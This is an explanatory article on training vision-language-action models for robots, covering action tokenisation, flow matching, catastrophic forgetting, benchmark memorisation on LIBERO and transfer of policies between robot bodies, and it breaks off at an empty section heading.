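### What deterministic games leave untested

ARC Prize says its games are deterministic, with closed-ended mechanics and goals. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same state always has the same result, so one clear exception refutes a rule. This is consistent with the theorem, in which the largest possible error is zero when P is 0 or 1.

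A gripper is less predictable, and may slip on the first attempt but hold on the second even though the model has done nothing differently. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about two dozen attempts to tell a grasp that works 70% of the time from one that works 90% of the time. A model that drops a rule after one failure would do well in the games but might abandon the better grasp, while one that always tries again would waste time on grasps that cannot work. The rules can also change during a task, for example when a floor gets wet or a battery runs down.

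The games are easier than many physical tasks in other ways too. Nothing changes while the player thinks, some games have an undo key, and a new level appears as soon as the player wins. A robot clearing a table gets no comparable signal that it has succeeded, and it cannot reverse a mistake such as breaking a glass.

The same games could test part of this if each action had a one-in-ten chance of failing. The player would then have to decide whether a surprising result was bad luck or evidence against its rule. Faisal reports, however, that the foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-4, will focus on tasks that require new ideas. The foundation hopes to launch it in early 2027.

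## Training a vision-language model to output robot actions

Robot developers usually train a vision-language model on recordings of the robot in use, so that it doesn't have to discover what its controls do, as a model playing an unfamiliar game must. This training turns it into a vision-language-action model (VLA), such as RT-2, but can damage the original model's knowledge.

### From demonstrations to motion

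The training data are demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through a task many times while software records the camera images, the robot's joint positions and the commands, together with an instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate". *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026) defines *imitation learning* as training that raises the probability the policy assigns to the demonstrated actions.

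One way to do this is to write the actions as tokens. The developers divide the range of each number in a command into bins and assign a token to each bin. The model then learns to predict action tokens just as it learned to predict words, by minimising the *cross-entropy* loss

L_token = −Σ log p(correct token, given the images, the instruction and the earlier tokens).

A correct token adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if the model gave it 0.5.

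Most VLAs predict a *chunk* of several actions at once. With one token per number, a chunk of 50 actions with seven numbers each takes 350 tokens, which is slow to generate. A method called FAST reduces the number of tokens by rewriting each number's changes over the chunk as a sum of waves, rounding the size of each wave, and merging common sequences into single tokens. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* that a VLA called π0-FAST still needs about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of motion.

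The alternative is to add a smaller network, the *action expert*, which reads the internal features of the vision-language model (the *backbone*) and outputs all the numbers in a chunk together. In π0, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, the action expert has about 300 million parameters and the backbone's language model has about 2 billion. π0 can produce about ten chunks a second.

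The action expert learns by *flow matching*. Let a be the demonstrated chunk, ω a chunk of random numbers, and τ a random number between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture

x = τ·a + (1 − τ)·ω

and has to predict ω − a, the difference between the noise and the demonstration. Its loss is the squared error, ‖ω − a − f(x)‖², where f(x) is its prediction. Suppose the demonstrated action is a movement of 3 cm, the noise is −1 and τ is 0.25. The network sees 0 and should predict −4. When the robot is running, the network starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts a fraction of its prediction. Ten steps of 0.4 would take −1 to 3.

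A simpler network could be trained to predict the action directly by minimising the squared error, but it would tend to average the demonstrations. If half the demonstrators pass a bottle on the left and half on the right, the average path runs into the bottle. Flow matching starts from random noise, and different noise samples can lead to paths on different sides of the bottle.

Predicting actions in chunks reduces the delay between movements, but the robot doesn't respond to new observations within a chunk. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) therefore predicts 20 actions, carries out the first ten, and then predicts again from a new observation.

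### Catastrophic forgetting

Each training step changes every trainable weight θ slightly, in the direction that reduces the loss L:

θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ,

where η is a small step size. If L measures only errors in robot actions, nothing in it opposes a change that makes the model worse at reading signs or recognising cartoon characters. Researchers call the resulting loss of earlier abilities *catastrophic forgetting*.

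Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, compared OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters, with the vision-language model it was built from. The original model scored 42.5 on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, and 35.0 on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images. OpenVLA scored 0 on TextVQA and 26.3 on MMMU. The zero may overstate the loss, because a model that answers every prompt with action tokens would fail TextVQA even if it could still read the text.

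The loss seems to affect robot control too. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) found that vision-language-action models (VLAs) trained on both robot data and vision-language data tended to do better on robot tasks that depend on general knowledge, though not in every category. The VLAs also differed in other ways, so the mixed data may not be the cause. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found that VLAs forget little when they learn tasks one after another, but a VLA could remember all its robot tasks and still have lost the ability to answer questions about a photograph.

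### Stopping the gradient

Driess and colleagues at Physical Intelligence trace part of the damage to the action expert. Its weights start out random, so early in training the corrections it sends back into the backbone help little and disturb features that already work. In one test, they told π0 to put a spoon in a bin, and it picked up a piece of trash instead.

The simplest way to protect the backbone is to freeze it and train only the action expert. Driess and colleagues report 0% performance with this approach. Ordinary vision-language training does not include robot control, and the frozen features evidently lacked information that the action expert needed.

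Their solution, *knowledge insulation*, trains the backbone and the action expert at the same time but on different errors. The backbone learns to predict FAST action tokens, along with captions, answers to questions about images, and the locations of objects. The action expert learns the same actions by flow matching. The total loss is

L = L_token + ‖ω − a − f(x)‖².

Without further measures, the second term would also change the backbone. The action expert's error, call it F, depends on the backbone's weights θ through the features h that the expert reads, so by the chain rule

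∂F/∂θ = ∂F/∂h · ∂h/∂θ.

A *stop-gradient* operator, sg(h), has the same value as h, but the training software treats its derivative as zero. Driess and colleagues apply it wherever the action expert reads the backbone's features. The expert can then learn to use the features without changing them, and the backbone still adapts to robot control through L_token. During training, they also prevent the expert from reading the FAST tokens, because those tokens encode the actions it is learning to predict. On the robot, the expert produces the motion and the system never generates the FAST tokens.

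The clearest gain was in training speed. On a table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the new model to reach similar performance. The new model also cleared the table in half the time π0-FAST took. On DROID, a set of tasks for real robot arms, it scored 0.55, against 0.49 for π0 and 0.45 for π0-FAST. Each score has a margin of ±0.09, so those differences could be due to chance. Training on both kinds of action output adds about 20% to the computation needed for training, but the model learns fast enough that it still needs less computation overall.

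The evidence on whether the stop-gradient helps the robot follow instructions is mixed. When the robot had to put particular items in a drawer, a version trained without the stop-gradient often ignored the instruction. On the table task, a version without it followed instructions well as long as its training included the vision-language data. Either the stop-gradient or the vision-language data can therefore help. Even with the full method, the robot sometimes ignores instructions, which Driess and colleagues attribute to correlations in the training data.

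Freezing can also work better than their 0% suggests. In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026), a VLA called VLA-Adapter averaged about 88% with a frozen backbone and 95% with a trainable one on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) describes a compromise of freezing the vision encoder and the lower half of the language model's layers during training on broad robot data, then unfreezing everything for the final task. This improved later performance by 3.7% on one benchmark and 3.4% on another.

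### Writing actions in ordinary language

Hancock and colleagues made the robot data more like the data the model had already been trained on. They used Google's Gemini to split recorded demonstrations into steps and write each step as a description in words, followed by its movements in plain numbers. In one example, the step is to grasp a yellow pepper, and one of its movements is `[0.007, -0.002, -0.045, 1.0]`, which moves the gripper 7 mm forward, 2 mm to the right and 4.5 cm down, and keeps it open. Before any robot training, Gemma 3 12B, the open model they used, assigned a much higher probability to such text than to the same actions written in rarely used tokens.

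Since the data needed less adaptation, they could use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and trains a small correction:

W′ = W + B·A.

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, B can be 4,096 × 16 and A can be 16 × 4,096. Training then adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA restricts how training can change the model, which limits how much the model can forget.

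To test whether the wording itself mattered, the researchers trained a second version in the same way, but replaced the ten digits in the actions with Gemma's ten least likely tokens. Both versions kept most of the original model's abilities:

| Model | MMMU | TextVQA | ChartQA (questions about charts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, before robot training | 46.0 | 68.9 | 55.1 |
| Actions in ordinary language | 42.7 | 64.9 | 58.3 |
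| Actions in rare tokens | 45.9 | 64.2 | 41.8 |

So LoRA probably did the most to prevent forgetting. Describing actions in ordinary language mattered more when the robot had to use what the model knew. In one task, the robot had to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a *Pokémon* character who does not appear in the robot data. The version with ordinary language succeeded in 60% of 30 trials and the version with rare tokens in 30%. The rare-token version had kept its general knowledge but was worse at using it to control the robot.

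On familiar tasks, OpenVLA outperformed the method after training on a much larger set of demonstrations. The method was also slow, taking a median of 6.1 seconds to plan and write each set of movements. The arm could not rotate its gripper, and a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to judge whether each step had succeeded.

*Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) proposes repairing the damage without further training, by merging a trained VLA's parameters with those of a vision-language model.

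### Stating the action space explicitly

A demonstration has to teach a model both what to do and what the numbers in a command mean, such as which direction is positive x and how far the gripper moves for a value of 1. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that learning these conventions uses up much of the robot data, and that developers should tell the model what they are instead.

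Their method, *explicit action-space grounding*, gives the model three things at every step. It draws the gripper's axes on the image from the wrist camera, explains the axes and units in the prompt, and states the distance from the gripper to the nearest surface ahead. The model replies with a line of text, such as:

`0|+0.60,+0.00,+0.80,+5.00|+0.00,+0.00,+1.00,+30.00|+1.00`

The 0 at the start means the task is not finished. The next group gives a direction and a distance of 5 cm, which amounts to a move of 3 cm along x and 4 cm straight ahead. The third group is a rotation of 30° about the forward axis, and the last number sets the gripper's opening. Ordinary geometry software converts the command into joint angles.

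With this interface and no robot training, Qwen-3.8-27B averaged 79.4% success on six real-arm tasks, each tried 30 times. It closed a laptop every time but folded a towel only a third of the time. π0.5, a newer Physical Intelligence VLA, averaged 43.9% after training on 10 demonstrations per task, 76.1% after 30 and 96.7% after 50. When the researchers varied the objects' positions, orientations and colours, Qwen still averaged 77.3%, while π0.5 trained on 50 demonstrations per task dropped to 40.2%. Qwen is a much larger model and reasoned before acting, so the interface does not explain the whole difference.

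Removing either the drawn axes or the distance information cut Qwen's success to 0% on all six tasks, an interface gap of 79 percentage points. This fits the kitchen tests, where a cursor that supplied distances also helped. Qwen also did worse without reasoning, averaging 11.7%. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), a reasoning model trained on LIBERO showed a similar dependence, averaging 74.4% at a very high effort setting and 21.9% at a low one.

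The same interface can be used for training. Developers write the demonstrated actions in the text format and apply the usual cross-entropy loss, keeping the axes and explanations in the input. Yi and colleagues used LoRA to train Qwen this way on the six original tasks and six harder ones that it had generally failed without training. Its success rate then averaged 75.5% across all twelve, close to the 77.8% of π0-FAST, which had already been trained on large amounts of robot data. However, it hung a cup on a peg in only 43.3% of attempts and did not improve at all at folding towels, so explaining the numbers in the input does not solve every problem of execution.

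A trained model can also produce badly formatted commands. Allowing only tokens that fit the format at each step prevents this. On LIBERO, the restriction raised the average success rate of a 0.8-billion-parameter model from 72.7% to 83.3%.

### High scores from familiar motions

Many VLAs score above 90% on LIBERO, where the test tasks differ from the training tasks only in tiny changes to where the objects start. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. In tests of OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, success fell to 0% under some of these changes.

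In one task, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the robot grasped at the empty space where it usually stood. Replacing the instruction with "xxx" hardly changed the motion. They conclude that the models had memorised action sequences and scene layouts.

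This can happen because, if the bottle stands in nearly the same place in all 50 demonstrations, the rules "reach for the bottle" and "reach for that place" produce nearly the same actions and nearly the same training loss. Training therefore does little to favor the first rule. A test with the bottle in its usual place cannot distinguish the two rules either.

Average scores on LIBERO-PRO can also hide the problem, because the memorised motion is usually still correct when an instruction is reworded or an object's colour changes. Singh and Kanjilal point out that OpenVLA averages 0.52 across the benchmark but solves none of the tests with moved objects or changed tasks. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) reports the same pattern in a newer VLA, which scored 93% with reworded instructions but 18% with changed positions and 21% with changed tasks.

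However, the models use the camera to adjust their movements rather than simply replaying them, even when they reach for the wrong object. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 381 attempts by π0.5 under changed conditions. In 69% of them, the robot followed a familiar behaviour, usually the original task but sometimes another task from its training. If the target moved by 10 cm, the robot usually followed it. When the researchers swapped the target with another object and then shifted both, in all nine attempts the robot tracked the object that had taken the target's place.

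This also helps explain why the robot could ignore "xxx". In most of LIBERO, the layout of the scene is enough to identify the task, so the policy doesn't need the instruction. In LIBERO-Goal, however, ten tasks share one scene, and changing the instruction often made π0.5 perform another task it had been trained on. The instruction therefore did affect its behavior, by selecting a motion it had already learned.

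### Training that breaks the link

More demonstrations of the same kind do not help much. Chen and colleagues varied the amount of training data from 25% to 100%, and success with swapped objects or changed tasks stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on the ordinary tests. They then added demonstrations in which the same instruction requires a different motion, mostly by mirroring the scene and the robot's path. Each training step included both the original and the altered version. The average success of π0.5 with swapped objects rose from 36% to 59%. On a real arm with objects in new positions, success rose from 3 of 40 attempts to 35 of 40.

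The two scenes must also look different to the model. When some scenes were mirrored from front to back, the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image, and success on the ordinary tests fell from 94% to 24%. The model had learned not to rely on the instruction alone, but it could not tell from the image which motion the scene required.

For RageVLA (November 2026), Singh and Kanjilal generated about 132,600 training examples with objects and furniture in new positions. They also trained a separate vision component to give the policy a list of objects and their coordinates, with a typical error under 3 mm. RageVLA scores 0.72 on LIBERO-PRO, compared with 0.53 for π0.5, the best earlier VLA. On the tests with moved objects and changed tasks, it averages 0.55, compared with at most 0.11 for the earlier models.

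That 0.11 is probably too low, because the score on changed tasks depends on which instruction the test software passes to the policy. When π0.5 received the instruction stored with the changed task, it averaged 0.26 on those tests, compared with 0.01 on the leaderboard. Part of the drop on changed tasks therefore came from the test software.

Singh and Kanjilal also checked that their policy uses the coordinates. When they shuffled the objects' positions in the list but left the camera images correct, success on one group of tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%.

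RageVLA has 0.21 billion parameters and much less general knowledge than π0.5, which has about 3 billion. Its advantage comes from varied training data and accurate positions, so a high score on LIBERO-PRO is not evidence that a policy has kept its world knowledge. RageVLA also learned from LIBERO's own objects, with labels from the simulator, and would need new training to recognise others. A larger general model may not need that training. Singh and Kanjilal note that ASPIRE, a system in which a language model writes and debugs a program for each task, also has high reported success when objects move or tasks change.

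## Moving a trained policy to a different robot body

A VLA learns from recordings of particular robots, so its commands suit those robots' arms, grippers and cameras. Collecting new demonstrations for every robot is slow, so developers would rather reuse a trained policy on the new body, which is called *embodiment transfer*. Even when the objects and the instruction stay the same, commands that moved the old robot correctly may move the new one to the wrong place.

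### What changes with the body

Joint angles are the hardest commands to reuse. Take a flat arm with two links of lengths a and b, a shoulder angle q₁ and an elbow angle q₂. Its hand is at

x = a·cos q₁ + b·cos(q₁ + q₂), y = a·sin q₁ + b·sin(q₁ + q₂).

When a two-link arm's joint angles are q₁ = 0 and q₂ = 90°, its hand is at (a, b), where a and b are the link lengths. An arm with two 30 cm links puts its hand at (30, 30), while an arm with links of 40 cm and 20 cm puts it at (40, 20), about 14 cm away. Both arms can reach 60 cm, but an arm with two 25 cm links can reach only 50 cm, so it cannot touch a cup 55 cm away.

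Other differences affect the policy even if it never mentions joints:

- **Gripper.** Longer fingers hit the table at a hand height that was safe before, and a different number of fingers calls for a different grasp.
- **Camera.** If the new camera sits 10 cm further to the left, an object 50 cm away appears 100 pixels further to the right, using the camera formula and focal length given earlier.
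- **Control rate.** Commands of 1 cm each move the hand at 20 cm a second if the robot accepts 20 of them a second, and at 5 cm a second if it accepts five.
- **Contact.** The same small movement towards a surface can press harder on one robot than on another, because their fingers and controllers differ.

The units and directions of the commands can also change. VLAs usually output *normalised* numbers between −1 and 1, which the robot's software multiplies by a scale s:

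movement = s × output.

A policy output of 0.5 moves the hand 2.5 cm on a robot whose actions are scaled to 5 cm, but 1 cm on a robot whose actions are scaled to 2 cm.

In closed loop, the policy can use camera feedback to correct some of this error. Suppose a policy trained at the 5 cm scale normally covers 90% of the remaining distance with each command. At the 2 cm scale, each command covers only 0.9 × 2/5, or 36%, so the robot arrives late. Moving a similar policy from the 2 cm scale to the 5 cm scale causes a worse problem. Each command then covers 0.9 × 5/2, or 225%, of the remaining distance, so the robot overshoots by more than the distance it started with, and the swings grow until the commands reach their limits.

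A rotated coordinate frame is worse still. If someone mounts the new robot's base a quarter turn to the left, a command to move 2.5 cm forward moves the hand 2.5 cm to the left instead. Each correction then moves the hand at right angles to the direction of the target, so the hand gets farther away. But an engineer who knows the angle can fix this with one line of code that rotates every command back.

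### Transfer without data from the new robot

Transfer is *zero-shot* when the trained policy runs on the new robot without further training on data from it. One way to attempt this is to have the policy command the hand, which most arms have, and let other software control the joints.

In the method of Yi and colleagues, the model gives movements along the gripper's own axes. Software rotates each movement into the coordinates of the robot's base, adds it to the gripper's current position, and solves for the joint angles that reach the new position. Only this last step, called *inverse kinematics*, depends on the lengths and joints of the arm.

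Yi and colleagues trained Qwen-3.8-27B on 30 demonstrations for each of six tasks, all recorded on a six-joint UR3 arm. They then ran the same weights on a seven-joint Flexiv arm. The policy succeeded in 115 of 180 attempts on the UR3 (63.9%) and 112 of 180 on the Flexiv (62.2%). With 180 attempts per arm, the true difference could be about 10 percentage points either way, but the policy clearly kept most of its ability on the new arm.

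This was an easy case because the two set-ups differed mainly in their arm joints, which inverse kinematics handles. Both arms carried the same Robotiq gripper and started each task with the hand in a matching position. The policy used only the wrist camera, which shows the gripper and the objects but little of the arm. The result is good evidence that a policy can ignore the joints when it commands the hand, but it doesn't show that the policy would work with different fingers or a different camera view.

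*LAP* (Zha, Hancock and colleagues, 2026) tested larger changes. Its method, language-action pre-training, trains the vision-language model to predict written descriptions of recorded movements, such as "move forward 5 cm". A fixed program generates each description from the net movement over 16 consecutive actions, rounded to whole centimetres and degrees.

The words are only training targets. A separate action expert learns the exact motions and drives the robot at 25 commands a second. As in the previous section, a stop-gradient keeps the action expert's training from altering the vision-language model. To avoid tying directions to one robot, the researchers wrote half of the descriptions relative to the robot's base and half relative to its hand, and specified which in the prompt. They also computed one scale from the whole training set and used it for every new robot, so an output of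 0.5 always represents the same distance.

The resulting model, LAP-3B, learned from open datasets covering many robots. Zha and colleagues ran it on three robots not in those datasets: a Franka arm with a different gripper and wrist camera, a six-joint YAM and a seven-joint Kinova. Each robot did two tasks, such as sorting objects or pulling a tissue from a box, with 20 attempts per task. LAP-3B succeeded in more than half of the attempts on average.

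Every published VLA in the comparison scored zero on all three robots, including π0.5-DROID, which had done about as well as LAP-3B on the robot it was trained for. That robot is also a Franka arm, so changing the gripper and camera was enough to reduce its score to zero. Several of these models already command the hand instead of the joints, and Zha and colleagues conclude that a shared end-effector action space is not enough by itself for transfer.

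A more informative baseline had the same architecture and training data as LAP-3B, but its vision-language model learned to predict FAST tokens instead of words. It succeeded about half as often as LAP-3B, so predicting words accounts for a gain of roughly 30 percentage points. On recordings from unseen robots, the two models' prediction errors were much closer, at 0.151 for LAP-3B and 0.168 for the baseline. But a small error can make a grasp fail, for example if the hand stops a centimetre short. The researchers saw a related baseline grab the tissue box instead of the tissue.

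All of these robots were single arms with two-fingered grippers, and harder tasks still needed new demonstrations. When the YAM had to hang a roll of tape on a rack, LAP-3B got about halfway through the task on average after training on 20 demonstrations. The baselines needed about 2.5 times as many demonstrations to do as well.

### Transfer with some data from the new robot

Most methods use some data from the target robot, but aim to need less of it than a policy trained from scratch. This works only if some of what the policy learned from the earlier data still applies to the new body.

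Sridhar, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations*, looked for descriptions of a task that stay nearly the same when the robot changes. They tried boxes around the relevant objects, short phrases such as "move left and down", and *end-effector traces*, the path that the gripper will follow across the camera image. A Kinova and a Panda carrying the same cup to the same sink need different joint movements, but their traces look much alike. The researchers trained a VLA to predict these descriptions as well as the actions, with the loss

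L = L_action + L_boxes + L_phrases + L_trace.

The simulation experiments first trained policies on IIWA, Kinova3 and UR5e arms, then added 50 human demonstrations per task from a new robot. The traces helped most. Predicting them while the robot was running made little difference, so the benefit came mainly from what the policy learned in training.

Two of the target robots were the same Panda arm with different grippers, which separates the effect of the gripper from that of the arm. One had a Robotiq gripper that also appeared in the earlier data. On that robot, a policy trained on 3,000 demonstrations per task from the other three arms often matched or beat one trained on 900 demonstrations from the Panda itself. On the Panda with its original hand, which was not in the earlier data, the transferred policy fell well short in the same comparison. In this test, a new gripper was a bigger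 obstacle than a new arm, which is another reason not to generalise from the UR3 and the Flexiv.

Sridhar and colleagues then moved the policies to two real arms, a Franka Research 3 and a ViperX 300 S, again with 50 demonstrations per task. The real robots also differed from the simulated ones in control rate and in whether a new command had to wait for the previous movement to finish. Adding the simulated data improved task progress by only 7% when the policy predicted actions alone. Training on the same data with the extra descriptions gave 28% more progress than training without them. Each result is based on 10 to 30 attempts per robot and task.

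VLAct, the model in *Beyond Data Scaling*, shares only the parts of a command that have the same meaning on different robots. The usual shortcut pads every robot's command to the same length, so if one arm has six joints and another has seven, the seventh number controls a gripper on the first arm and a joint on the second. VLAct gives the gripper its own shared position, keeps incompatible joints in separate positions, and leaves unused positions out of the loss. It also measures angles around the circle, so 179° and −179° count as 2° apart instead of 358°.

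VLAct was trained on data from Franka arms and a two-armed AgileX robot, then fine-tuned for a simulated GR-1 humanoid that it had never controlled. VLAct succeeded in 54.0% of attempts, compared with 48.8% for a version with the same vision-language model and fine-tuning but no earlier robot training, and 47.6% for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6. With only a fifth of the humanoid data, VLAct still reached 49.5%, about the same as the version without earlier robot training reached with all of it.

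VLAct did much worse on another unfamiliar body, the two-armed ARX X5, which it controlled in simulation on the RoboDojo benchmark. In August 2026, it succeeded in 7.6% of attempts, compared with 3.2% for StarVLA-α, which also builds on Qwen3-VL. The benchmark is hard, and the leader at the time scored 19.3%, so VLAct's low score can't be attributed to the new body alone.

### Predicting the video as well as the action

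The vision-language models behind most VLAs learned from still images and text, which show what a folded shirt looks like but not how it moves while someone folds it. *World action models* start from video generators instead. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, describe DreamZero, a model from NVIDIA with 14 billion parameters. From the instruction and the recent camera images, it predicts the next stretch of video together with the robot's actions:

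p(video, actions | past) = p(video | past) × p(actions | past, video).

The first factor predicts video of what should happen. The second, called *inverse dynamics*, gives the motor commands that would make it happen. One network learns both. After the robot carries out a chunk of actions, real camera images replace the predicted ones, so errors in the predicted video do not build up.

This split suggests why experience might transfer between bodies. How a cloth folds depends little on who folds it, while the motor commands for folding it depend heavily on the body. A new robot should therefore mainly need data about its own motor commands, and videos of other bodies should improve the model's knowledge of how objects behave, even without any record of those bodies' commands.

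Ye and colleagues tested both ideas with DreamZero, which they had trained on about 500 hours of data from the AgiBot G1, a mobile robot with two arms. To improve it on unfamiliar tasks, they added either 20 minutes of video from a YAM robot or 12 minutes of video of people. Task progress rose by more than 42% relative to the same model without the videos. DreamZero averaged 39.5% progress in the main test of unfamiliar tasks, and a relative gain of 42% from there would bring it to about 56%.

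They also moved the AgiBot model to the YAM, using 30 minutes of *play data*, in which an operator moves varied objects about without repeating set tasks. The project page, *DreamZero*, reports that this data consisted of 55 recordings and that the researchers used no other YAM data. It shows the robot handling objects absent from those recordings, including pumpkins and teddy bears. The examples show that the robot can follow new instructions after very little training, but not how reliably.

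Progress scores are also higher than success rates because they give credit for partly finished tasks. On unfamiliar tasks with a Franka arm, a separately trained DreamZero averaged 49% progress but completed 22.5% of attempts, while π0.5 averaged 33% progress and completed 7.5%. Most of DreamZero's failures began with a mistake in the video it generated, and the robot then accurately carried out the motions shown.

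The main results compare as follows:

| Study | From | To | Data from the target robot | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | UR3 | Flexiv | None | 62.2% success | 63.9% on the UR3 |
| Zha and colleagues | Many robots in open datasets | Altered Franka, YAM, Kinova | None | Over 50% success | About half as much with FAST tokens |
| Sridhar and colleagues | Three simulated arms | Two real arms | 50 demonstrations per task | 28% more progress | Same data, actions only |
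| *Beyond Data Scaling* | Franka, AgileX | Simulated GR-1 humanoid | All, or a fifth, of the GR-1 data | 54.0%, or 49.5%, success | 48.8% with all the GR-1 data and no earlier robot training |
| Ye and colleagues | YAM or human video | AgiBot G1 | About 500 hours, already used | Over 42% more progress (relative) | Same model without the videos |
| Ye and colleagues | AgiBot G1 | YAM | 30 minutes of play | Handles unfamiliar objects | – |

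The rows cannot be ranked because their tasks, robots and measures differ. The pair of robots that shared a gripper had the highest success rate without data from the target robot.

### What a success rate leaves out

Two policies can reach the same success rate on a new robot after very different amounts of work. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) tried to make that work visible in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, a survey from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). They define the *embodiment gap* as the gap between a reusable model or dataset and its use on a particular robot. The definition excludes problems that could occur without switching robots, such as a change in lighting.

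The survey arranges 21 systems and groups of methods on a map with two axes:

| Axis | Categories, from furthest from physical motion to closest |
|---|---|
| What the robots share | The meaning of tasks; where objects are and where to act on them; how an object should move; actions and skills; a description of the robot's body |
| Where the main work remains | Connecting plans to the robot's skills; matching outputs to its controller; making contact and controlling force; stopping safely and recovering |

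Methods that share something closer to motion across robots also tend to leave work closer to motion on the new robot, but not always. OpenVLA and UMI (a hand-held gripper for recording human demonstrations) both share actions but leave different work. OpenVLA's outputs still have to match the new robot's controller. UMI's recorded hand movements already suit many arms, and the harder job is to reproduce them with stable contact. The row for safe stopping and recovery has no methods in it.

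Three researchers independently placed each method on the map. All three agreed on what was shared for 16 of the 21 groups, but on where work remained for only 10. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.78 for what was shared and 0.33 for the remaining work. Most disagreements were about whether a method's main remaining work was matching the controller or handling contact. The researchers settled these cases by discussing them and adding a rule. The map is therefore a sound account of what methods share but a rougher one of the work that remains, which matters most to someone with a new robot.

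That uncertainty is partly due to details missing from papers. Domae and colleagues propose an 11-item checklist that includes the data collected on the target robot, the parts of the model that changed, the calibration of cameras and coordinate frames, and the number of times a person had to step in. When they tried to fill it in for nine groups of published methods, they could not find how often people intervened or how the robot recovered from failures for seven of them, or enough detail about the set-up for three. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a robot that succeeds 80% of the time needs a technician to realign its camera every morning, which would make it less useful.

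They also recommend plotting performance against the amount of work done on the target robot, which they call an *embodiment adaptation curve*. The UR3 experiments by Yi and colleagues provide data for one such curve. On the six simpler tasks, π0-FAST needed 40 demonstrations per task to do about as well as π0.5 did with 30. VLAct's curve on the humanoid is flatter. It scored 49.5% with a fifth of the data, 51.0% with half and 54.0% with all of it, so a team short of time could reasonably stop early.

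Such a curve counts only the work of collecting demonstrations. The untrained Qwen model would sit at zero demonstrations, since it needed none for the same tasks. But someone had to fit a depth camera to the wrist and measure its exact position relative to the gripper so that the software could draw the axes in the right place.

### Whether more data will close the gap

Researchers disagree about how much of this work larger datasets will eliminate. In 2025, *Science Robotics* published a debate among eight roboticists on whether data would solve robotics and automation. One of them, Ken Goldberg, argues elsewhere that robotics cannot copy the path of language models. The internet has enormous amounts of text and images, but no comparable dataset pairs what a robot sees with the commands it should send. He thinks that robots will gather useful data at scale only once they are reliable enough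 to deploy, and that making them that reliable will take conventional engineering as well as learning.

The small number of robot bodies in the training data is another constraint. Zha and colleagues point out that Open X-Embodiment, a large shared collection of robot data, covers only a few dozen types of robot. A laboratory can record a thousand more hours on an arm it owns, but this adds no data on other arms.

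The argument for more data is that language and vision models improved as more varied examples replaced hand-built parts. Ye and colleagues' results partly support this argument. Ordinary VLAs trained only on the 500 hours of AgiBot data scored close to zero, even on familiar types of task. The best VLA pretrained on thousands of hours of data from various robots averaged 27.4% progress, though Ye and colleagues suggest that some of that gain may come from repeated demonstrations on similar robots. DreamZero reached 62.2% on the same tasks without data from any other robot, because its video generator had already learned from the web. If videos of people can teach robots, the data shortage Goldberg describes is less severe than a count of robot recordings implies.

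In several of the transfer results, however, data helped only in a suitable form. Sridhar and colleagues added simulated demonstrations, but these were of little use on real arms until the policy also learned to predict traces and descriptions. Zha and colleagues roughly doubled success on new robots with no additional data. For the same reason, *Beyond Data Scaling* argues that developers should work on what a model retains from each recording as well as collect more recordings.

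Part of the dispute comes from treating the gap as one problem. The scale in the normalisation example and the angle of a rotated base are both numbers in a settings file. An engineer can look them up, so learning them from thousands of demonstrations would be a waste. Contact behaviour, such as how a particular rubber fingertip will slip on a wet plate, isn't in any settings file. Engineers can measure some of it and design controllers that tolerate the rest, but more data could also help most here, provided the recordings include force and touch. Most robot datasets consist mainly of images and movements, so collecting more of the same wouldn't supply that information.

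A policy with a memory could also learn to adapt by itself. If an output of 0.5 moves the hand 1 cm instead of the expected 2.5 cm, the policy has enough information to correct the scale. Domae and colleagues suggest recording how people adjust a robot to get it working, along with the failures and recoveries, so that future models can learn how to adapt.

NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* states that moving a model to a robot of a different form still requires fine-tuning, and that transfer between very different bodies remains an open problem. An experiment could test whether training on more kinds of robot helps by keeping the total number of demonstrations fixed, varying the number of bodies they come from, and measuring success on a robot with an unfamiliar gripper. If success kept rising with the number of bodies, collecting data from more kinds of robot would be worthwhile.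 If it levelled off after a few, closing the remaining gap would require better representations, better controllers or records of contact.

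## Contact, force and speed on robots driven by general-purpose models

Moving a VLA to a new robot usually takes some retraining. GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026, can control many robots without any. It receives camera images and readings from the robot and replies with positions for the gripper. Williams reports that within a month, people had shown Astra slicing cucumbers, driving a car in a parking lot and, on its fifth try, painting a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. These demonstrations don't measure how often it fails.

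### High scores in simulation

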